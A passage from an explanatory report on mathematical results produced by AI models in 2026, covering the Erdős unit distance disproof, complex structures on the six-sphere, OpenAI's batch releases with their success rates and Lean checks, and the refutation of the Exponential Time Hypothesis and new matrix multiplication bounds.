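3. Find steps in the grid whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Two points that differ by such a step are exactly one unit apart in the plane. Dividing a factor by its mirror image produces such a step. In the Gaussian integers, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is the step (3, 4) in the grid with spacing 1/5.
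4. Show that there are enough of these steps to give at least about (AB)^f unit pairs, for some constant B greater than 1. The number of pairs is then at least about n^(1+δ), with δ = log B / log A. Since A and B do not depend on f, δ stays the same as n grows.

The hard part is keeping B above 1. In most number fields a prime splits into ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, and only some combinations of ideals correspond to actual numbers. The ideals fall into classes, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives an actual number. If each ideal may appear up to k times, there are (k + 1)^f combinations, so some class must contain at least (k + 1)^f divided by the number of classes of them. If the number of classes grows no faster than C^f for some constant C, this is large enough when k is large enough.

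The proof therefore needs infinitely many fields in which the classes grow this slowly and one chosen prime always splits completely. These come from a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich about towers of fields, in which each field contains the one before. The symmetries of such a tower form a group, described by d generators and the relations between them. If there are at most d²/4 relations, the group is infinite, so the tower never ends.

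In Alon and colleagues' example, only the primes up to 17 may have repeated factors, which limits the number of classes. The group has 5 generators and at most 5 relations, and making the prime 101 split completely adds one more. The total of at most 6 relations is below the limit of 25/4 = 6.25, so there are infinitely many suitable fields.

### What the expert readers added

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. They then consulted outside experts, including Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who knew the theory of Golod–Shafarevich towers. Litt wrote that he quickly convinced himself the solution was correct.

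Alon, Litt and seven other mathematicians wrote the companion paper. They confirmed the proof and found that parts of it were more complicated than necessary. The model had used many splitting primes, so it had to balance their number against the growth in the number of classes. Will Sawin of Princeton saw that one prime was enough, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. The new version takes a few pages to explain to a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Wang thought people might have been less willing to check a longer argument.

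The nine also identified earlier work that the model had used or reinvented without citing. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of ideals, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with infinitely many splitting primes. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

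Sawin explained why people had missed this step. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number field, but he calculated that every such field gives the same bound. That result gives no reason to expect a sequence of larger fields to do better. Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree and made no progress. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

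Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He had at first thought the conjecture had been proved, which he believed would have needed a major new idea, and he was relieved that the paper instead contained a counterexample. In the companion paper, he suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this result, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try fields of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short.

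An experiment soon afterwards supports that guess. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believed that the same group of experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent reading the AI's. But she added that without the AI's proof, they would have had no particular reason to look for one.

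The experts could judge this proof but not how often the model produces proofs of this quality. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many problems were in the collection or how the model did on the others. Wood warned that the result also does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI ran the model on the unit distance problem again, and with the largest budget it succeeded about half the time. The first success was therefore not a fluke, but this success rate is only for a problem that OpenAI already knew the model could solve.

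### Improvements and a second disproof

The simplified proof gives an explicit δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so small that n^δ reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin tightened every step the same month and raised δ to 0.014, for which n^δ reaches 2 when n is about 2 × 10²¹. The upper bound proved in 1984 corresponds to a δ of 1/3, so the true exponent is still unknown.

Grids can still do better for small sets of points. Understanding AI shows a pattern of 1,345 points, built similarly to the model's, that has 5,916 unit pairs, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

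Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians have since used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which says that a set of numbers must have many different sums or many different products. They found a set of real numbers with fewer of both than the conjecture predicts. The conjecture for whole numbers remains open.

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had also disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of the model worked on the problem, then one copy summarised their ideas and passed them to further copies. Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

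Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a Lean version of a one-page disproof by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. The argument appears to be the same. The disproof shows that for every constant C there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. This refutes the precise bound Erdős proposed in 1946, but not the weaker conjecture of n^(1+o(1)), because C/log log n still shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's result refutes both the precise bound and the weaker conjecture.

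### The Lean version

In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard recalls that his first question about OpenAI's counterexample was whether it had been formalised in Lean. At first it had not. Less than a week later he heard from Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist who works for Logical Intelligence. The company's *Aleph Prover* reports that its AI system of the same name formalised the disproof. A public repository, plby's *Erdos90*, also contains a Lean proof.

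The Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, or about 67,000 lines for each of the 18 pages of the prose proof. The formalisation makes it very unlikely that the readers all missed an error, but it could not have shown that one splitting prime was enough or which step was new.

### Hopf's question about the six-sphere

The second case concerns complex structures. A complex structure on a space labels its points with complex numbers, patch by patch, so that calculus with complex numbers works everywhere. The ordinary sphere has one. Every point except the north pole gets a complex number z, and every point except the south pole gets a complex number w. Where both labels apply, w = 1/z. This formula can be differentiated in the complex sense, so the two patches fit together.

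In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spaces of even dimension have a complex structure. He showed that the spheres of dimension 4 and 8 do not, and within a few years mathematicians had ruled out every other sphere except those of dimension 2 and 6. A complex structure on the six-sphere would describe each point with three complex numbers. Over the decades people proposed proofs for and against its existence, but all of them were flawed.

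On 23 August 2026, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript, by an internal version of Claude, that constructs a family of complex structures on the six-sphere. Liu says that Claude worked under Alpöge's direction, but Engel notes in *Complex structures on S⁶* (2026) that the details of how the two worked together are undocumented. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude found the central idea or Alpöge guided Claude to it. *Combs and complex structures on the six-sphere* (2026) lists Claude and Alpöge as the manuscript's authors, while *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on S⁶* (2026) lists only Alpöge.

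### Building a sphere from tori

The construction builds the six-sphere out of tori. A three-dimensional sphere can be built in a similar way from circles, with one circle above each point of an ordinary sphere. Philip Engel, a geometer at the University of Illinois Chicago, describes the steps roughly as follows:

1. Place an elliptic curve, which is a torus with two real dimensions, above each point of the ordinary sphere. At three special points, 0, 1 and ∞, the curve becomes singular.
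2. Attach a copy of the complex plane without zero to each point of each curve. Then identify points that differ by a certain shift along the curve combined with a rescaling of the plane. Above each ordinary point this leaves a torus with four real dimensions, so the whole space has six.
3. Fill the gap above ∞, and replace what lies above 0 and 1 with new surfaces. Nearby tori wrap around these surfaces three times at 0 and four times at 1.
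4. Check that every loop in the finished space can shrink to a point and that the space has the same homology as the six-sphere, meaning the same count of holes in every dimension. Theorems from the 1960s then imply that it is the six-sphere.

The last step depends on two integers, m and n, which describe how the new surfaces at 0 and 1 are attached. The homology is right if 4m + 3n is 1 or −1, for example when m = 1 and n = −1. Varying the amount of rescaling in step 2 also gives a family of different complex structures.

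This construction contradicts a 1998 theorem by Frédéric Campana, Jean-Pierre Demailly and Thomas Peternell that no complex structure on the six-sphere can have a map of this kind to the ordinary sphere. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, Quanta's newsletter about mathematics and AI, that mathematicians now think the theorem is wrong. The theorem may have discouraged people from looking for such a construction, and its error seems to have gone unnoticed for nearly 30 years.

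### Where the checking stands

Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Kakaes that the manuscript was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly.

The manuscript describes the tori mainly through a matrix of formulas, which Engel says obscures the geometry. He wrote a self-contained, more geometric proof of about 24 pages. He used ChatGPT to explore the manuscript and draft arguments, then verified the mathematics himself. Engel's proof is the strongest evidence so far from expert reading, but it is not a fully independent check because it reworks several of the manuscript's arguments.

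Boris Alexeev, now at OpenAI, proved a version of the statement in Lean. Abouzaid said this was making mathematicians confident that the six-sphere has a complex structure, but that they had only begun to understand Alpöge's proof and how it relates to the Lean version. In November, Liu wrote that experts considered the construction plausible and were still checking it.

Other geometers are building on the construction. *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on S⁶* cites at least eight other papers from 2026 on this or closely related constructions, including one on a two-parameter family for the six-sphere. Engel has released a program that calculates the homology of many spaces built this way, since it is still unclear which six-dimensional spaces the method can produce.

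## OpenAI's mass releases of August and October 2026

OpenAI has also published results in batches too large for the close reading that the unit distance and six-sphere proofs received. It released ten results on 1 August 2026 and 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

### The ten results of August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results from an internal version of Astra, which the company released in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI says Astra generated the mathematical arguments and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

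| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Lower ceilings on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space, down to a value called the Cohn–Elkies threshold |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on how many code words can all differ from one another in a given number of places, with similar limits for points on a sphere |
| Non-sofic groups | A construction showing that they exist |
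| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproof of the claim that certain groups are uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators built from the groups |
| Arithmetic circuits | New minimum sizes for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum parallel repetition | If two players who share quantum entanglement cannot always win a game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially |
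| Closest vector problem | Finding a lattice point even roughly as close to a target as the closest one is computationally hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A new lower bound, which resolves Erdős Problem 183 |
| Extremal number conjectures | Results on two conjectures about graphs that avoid given patterns, which resolve Erdős Problems 146 and 180 |

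The Ramsey result concerns n points with a line between every two of them, each line in one of k colours. If n is large enough, three of the lines must form a triangle of a single colour. The smallest n that guarantees this is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. Astra showed that this number grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours increases.

### What a non-sofic group settles

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Permutations of a finite set of points can represent any finite group exactly. Some infinite groups have no exact model of this kind, so in 1999 Mikhail Gromov introduced a looser condition, later named soficity. A group is sofic if, for every finite selection of its elements and every error rate ε > 0, there is a finite set of n points, with a permutation of the points for each selected element, such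 that:

1. If g, h and their product gh are all in the selection, then applying the permutation for h followed by the one for g has the same effect as the permutation for gh on at least (1 − ε)n points.
2. The permutation for every selected element except the identity moves at least (1 − ε)n points.

Without the second condition, every group would qualify, because one could represent each element by the permutation that moves nothing.

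The whole numbers, with addition as the operation, form a sofic group. In a row of 1,000 points, the number 3 can be represented by moving every point three places to the right, with the three that fall off the end filling the gap at the start in any order. The numbers 5 and 8 can be represented in the same way. Moving by 3 and then by 5 has the same effect as moving by 8 on at least the first 992 points, so the error rate is at most 0.8%. A long enough row makes the error rate as small as one likes.

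Mathematicians wanted to know whether every group is sofic, partly because they had proved several theorems only for sofic groups. One of these, proved by Gromov, is about cellular automata in which each element of a group has a coloured cell and every cell updates its colour by the same local rule. If the group is sofic and two different patterns never lead to the same next pattern, then every pattern is the successor of some pattern. With finitely many cells, this follows by counting, because the N possible patterns have N different successors, which must be all N patterns. A sofic group is close enough to a finite one for a version of this count to work.

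If every group were sofic, the theorem would hold for every group. Astra's construction rules out that route to a general proof, but does not by itself provide an automaton that breaks the rule. Proving that a group is not sofic requires a selection of elements and an error rate for which no finite set of points works.

### Lean proofs and a bill of $2,000

OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten results with the 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reports that the code contains no `sorry`, so none of the proofs has an acknowledged gap. Readers still had to compare the ten formal statements with the original problems.

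OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per result, at its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had no public price yet. It later cost about twice as much as Sol, so the same number of tokens would cost about $4,000.

The $2,000 covers finding the solutions but excludes most of the expense, such as preparing the manuscripts, translating the proofs into Lean, paying the people who helped, and training the model. OpenAI also called the ten results "a selection" and did not say how many other problems Astra had tried. If Astra had tried 1,000 problems at an average of $200 each, the search would have cost $200,000. A successful proof can therefore be cheap to generate, but the cost of obtaining ten can't be inferred from the $2,000.

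### The dispute over credit

OpenAI said in its first announcement that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Some mathematicians objected that two of the most exciting results relied on ideas from recent papers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own in its paper. He accused the company of research misconduct and of "running roughshod" over earlier work.

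The key step in the non-sofic result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, but he and some colleagues then found the result less novel than it had seemed. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity for implying that research on the problem had stalled.

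OpenAI replied that it was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and planned small updates to the paper that week. It also changed the announcement to say only that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem.

The Lean proofs cannot settle these objections, because none of them concerns whether the theorems are true. Miller's complaint is the more serious one because it is about missing credit in the paper itself. For the non-sofic group, the evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the announcement made the achievement look more isolated than it was. Astra combined existing ideas to answer a question that their authors had left open, which is a common way for mathematics to advance.

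### About 4,000 problems, mostly one prompt each

Two months later, OpenAI published far more results, in 722 manuscripts, and said how many problems it had attempted. It had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts present solutions or progress in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent that had received a single prompt.

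The topics range from central conjectures to recreational puzzles. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's guide, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), covers 103 of the groups. One contains a proof that five colours are not enough for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which would leave 6 and 7 as the possible answers. Another is about a game in which two players take turns claiming squares on a grid, and one tries to build Snaky, a shape made of six squares. According to the paper, that player can do so in 21 moves.

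A typical result needed little computing power. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis published by Paradigm 3, very roughly estimates the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. One exception was a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI said did not come from its standard procedure.

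### Success rates under different definitions

OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, according to Leech and colleagues. The remaining 10% must be progress of other kinds. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as solved:

| What counts as solved | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
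| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution only | about 234 | 5.9% |

Each of the 372 groups counts as one problem in these rates, although some groups contain several results. The group headed by the Unique Games Conjecture, for instance, also includes separate papers on the difficulty of three other computational problems. The rates also depend on OpenAI's claims being correct. Removing all three withdrawn manuscripts from the count of full solutions would lower the strict rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, but undiscovered errors could lower it further.

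Failures also raise the cost of each success. If all 4,000 attempts had cost as much as the average successful one, the total would have been between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The actual total could be outside that range, because failed attempts may have run longer or stopped sooner.

The model succeeded on prominent problems as well as obscure ones. Leech and colleagues report apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if the model attempted all 500, that is a rate of 18%, about three times its overall rate for full solutions. It may have been better at problems with a large literature, or OpenAI may have put more effort into famous ones. Counterexamples accounted for only 78 of the 372 results (21%).

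### Why the Lean share is 42% or 45%

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. In November, Buzzard wrote in a post for the Xena Project that about 45% of the papers had Lean code. The figures most likely differ because OpenAI added more proofs in between, since it had promised to update the repository as it obtained them. Different ways of counting may also explain some of the difference. Fortnow, for example, marks a whole group of papers as formalised if the repository contains a Lean proof for that group, so counting groups and counting papers can give different percentages.

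Neither figure is the share of main theorems that Lean has checked, because some of the code, as Buzzard found, proves something else.

Leech and colleagues contrast the model's success rate on the 4,000 problems with the higher rate, 45%, that OpenAI had given in an earlier announcement. This 45% is separate from the 45% that concerns Lean, and the two success rates may not come from equally difficult problems.

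### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before the October release. The company put the papers in a public repository, with rules for revising and citing them, and promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model worked. In August, it had published the model's narration of its thinking for all ten results. In October, it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372, and Leech and colleagues note that only those ten came with their prompts. They also object to the repository's use of the name "reasoning traces", because the summaries condense the model's reasoning rather than record what it wrote as it worked.

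Outsiders cannot check whether the prompts for the other 362 contained mathematical hints. A single prompt can state the problem in one sentence, or it can also suggest a method and list the relevant papers. If most results came from one prompt, as claimed, then no one guided the model step by step during that work, but the prompt itself may have included guidance.

OpenAI disclosed more about failures than it had in August. It gave the total number of problems attempted, about 4,000, so readers can calculate a success rate, which most earlier announcements did not allow. But it did not list the problems the model failed to solve, which readers would need to compare its performance across fields or levels of difficulty.

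### Withdrawals, repairs and outside checks

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. One of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, for Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties.

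According to Retraction Watch, the company also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one mistake had affected three papers and suspected people would find more errors.

The 17 withdrawn or revised papers, 2.4% of the 722, include only those with problems that OpenAI had acknowledged within about two days. The true share of papers with errors is probably much higher, since OSVerify found mistakes in every OpenAI preprint it examined. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level, so a high share of flawed papers would not mean that a high share of the theorems are false.

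The papers build on one another, which adds to the risk. One example is the model's work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists, but the version that asks about solutions in fractions remained open. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for instance, has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, but also solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000.

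One way to extend the 1970 result would be to write a formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, using only the existence of solutions to an equation. Nobody had found such a formula, and the model's 62-page proof does not need one. But the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity, a link between number theory and certain highly symmetric functions. Both were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so checking all 62 pages would not have been enough to confirm the full argument.

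People outside OpenAI have confirmed individual results. Someone has repeated the Lean check of the result on the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Researchers have also re-proved the result on faster matrix multiplication. In notes quoted by Fortnow, OpenAI warns that some of the papers without a Lean proof "could have issues".

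## Algorithms and complexity: results that others re-proved

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several central questions about how quickly computers can solve problems. Outside researchers re-proved two of the most important results within days or weeks, often with simpler or more explicit arguments. The new proofs are strong evidence that the results are correct, because a different argument is unlikely to contain the same mistake. They also show that people can understand the results, which a Lean proof alone does not show.

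### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". For instance, setting x and z to true and y to false makes the clauses (x or y), (not x or z) and (not y or not z) all true.

Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In August 2026 the best known algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. That is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 variables, but each extra variable still multiplies the time by about 1.3.

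In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. A stronger version, SETH, states that when clauses can have up to k variables, the best possible time approaches 2ⁿ as k grows, which would make trying every combination almost optimal for large k.

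OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own the next day. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound for the two refutations' algorithms, 2^(Cn log log n / √log n) steps for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

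### How OpenAI's algorithm works

Both algorithms count the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain OpenAI's main idea with an example that has just two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z):

1. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and turn each clause into a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. For "x or y", this is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Multiply the two polynomials and add up the results for all eight combinations of x, y and z. The total is the number of solutions, 5.
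2. The clauses share y, so one cannot count their solutions separately. In the second clause only, replace y with (1 − t)y + tz, where t is an adjustable number. The total becomes 5 − 2t.
3. At t = 1 the second clause is "z or z", and the clauses no longer share a variable. Three combinations of x and y satisfy the first clause and one value of z satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The total is a straight line with slope −2. Following the line back from t = 1 to t = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the number of solutions to the original problem.

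With more variables, the total is a polynomial of higher degree, so the algorithm needs the polynomial's value and rates of change at several values of t. In a hard formula, no single value of t separates the variables completely. The algorithm therefore tries every possibility for a small amount of information shared by groups of variables, such as how many variables in a group are true. The main difficulty is keeping the total number of steps well below 2ⁿ. An appendix to OpenAI's paper gives a slightly better bound by combining tables of numbers along a network.

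### Anthropic's algorithm and the simpler proofs

Anthropic's algorithm uses a different construction, which Majdoddin (2026) describes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper written with Claude. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every two nodes share a string of bits, and the number of solutions is a sum over all possible strings. It rewrites this sum as simpler sums that are added or subtracted, then merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each further round squares the number of nodes, which doubles its logarithm, and divides the exponent per bit by √2. After many rounds, the exponent per bit is proportional to 1/√log K for a network of K nodes, which produces the √log n in the running time.

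According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Even so, the paper's listing gives the level of human understanding as "some parts".

OpenAI told several complexity theorists about its refutation before releasing it, and the theorists explained this in a *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams would verify and study the proof. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time.

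In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that needs no advanced background. They say that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, try out constructions and turn sketches into proofs (quoted in Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) recovers the refutation by another construction, though without the full bound.

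These researchers could all read the AI-generated proofs first, so their work does not show that people would have found the result unaided. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs are more independent of each other, since Anthropic says the two models worked separately. Both companies released Lean proofs. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound (Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

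### Hardness results that lost their support

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard, by showing that a fast algorithm for one of them would also solve SAT faster than one of the hypotheses allows. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding k points that are all linked to one another in a network of n points. Checking every group of k points takes about n^k steps, and ETH implied that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. SETH implied that finding two perpendicular vectors among n takes about n² steps, even when the vectors have fairly few coordinates. Both conclusions have lost this support but may still be true.

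Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. SH states that no algorithm solves SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n raised to any fixed power below 1. The table compares the running times that each hypothesis rules out.

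| Problem with n points | Under ETH | Under SH, for every ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a network with three colours | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Find a round trip through every point of a planar network | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Place guards to watch over a terrain | 2^(o(n^(1/3))) | 2^(n^(1/3−ε)) |
| Map one network onto another so that links stay links | 2^(o(n log n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |

The first three results still hold almost unchanged, but the last one is weakened more, because SH does not distinguish between running times whose exponents differ by a factor of log n. SH is also unproved. The main reason to believe it is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, which was also the main reason to believe ETH.

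P versus NP remains open, since the new algorithms are still far from polynomial. They also give no new results for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many variables.

### Matrix multiplication and Strassen's seven products

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, which is 8 for 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only 7. To multiply the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by the matrix with rows (e, f) and (g, h), calculate

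- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The answer has rows (m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, m₃ + m₅) and (m₂ + m₄, m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆). For example, m₃ + m₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is the correct top-right entry.

The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, so the method works for matrices of any size. Doubling the size multiplies the work by about 7 instead of 8. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices then takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, instead of 1.07 billion. For n × n matrices, the number of steps grows like n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81.

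The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. AlphaEvolve had looked for identities like Strassen's for small matrices, but the record upper bounds on ω came from theoretical methods that save operations only for enormous matrices. By 2026 the record was 2.371177, as Pass (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

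### The faster method and its re-proofs

In October OpenAI lowered the record to 2.258 and then to 9/4 (2.25). According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof of the 9/4 bound is 13 pages and comes with a Lean version. The proof shows that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't construct them, and Pass then constructed them explicitly.

The new approach starts from polynomials, which are cheap to multiply. Suppose you want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄, where all five have the form r + sz. Three multiplications are enough:

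1. Multiply A by P₁ − zP₂, by P₂ − zP₃ and by P₃ − zP₄.
2. Multiply the second result by z and the third by z², then add all three. The middle terms cancel, which leaves AP₁ − z³AP₄.
3. AP₁ contains no power above z², so the first three coefficients of the sum are those of AP₁. The first result then gives AP₂, which in turn gives AP₃ and AP₄.

This does not yet save any work overall, because the polynomials in step 1 are longer than the original ones. But with more polynomials, a gap opens in the sum between AP₁ and the last product. OpenAI's construction fits part of another product into such a gap, and Pass generalised it so that c multiplications give c + 2 results. Repeating this in many variables gives an exponent as close as one likes to

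(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, slightly better than the old record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4 as c grows.

Other researchers re-proved the bound with different tools. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual rules of arithmetic). They also showed that their proof's ingredients cannot give an exponent below 9/4. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave another proof for every field, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives a third. All these proofs build on OpenAI's polynomial constructions, so they are less independent than the two refutations of ETH. Still, so many specialists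 would probably have noticed a mistake in those constructions.

### The matching lower bound

Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof on 24 November that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. Together with the faster method, this makes the exponent ω exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected it to be 2.

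A proof of the lower bound must cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. Amanov and colleagues' limit from October applied only to one set of ingredients, so it could not have established the bound. The re-proofs above all concern the faster method and don't support the lower bound. The main evidence for it is OpenAI's own proof, which includes a Lean formalisation of the exponent.

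### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and a clever method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, and the standard method takes about n³. Most experts believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (1 November 2026) published a two-year-old draft that gave reasons for these beliefs, mainly many people's failed attempts and the writer's own opinion.

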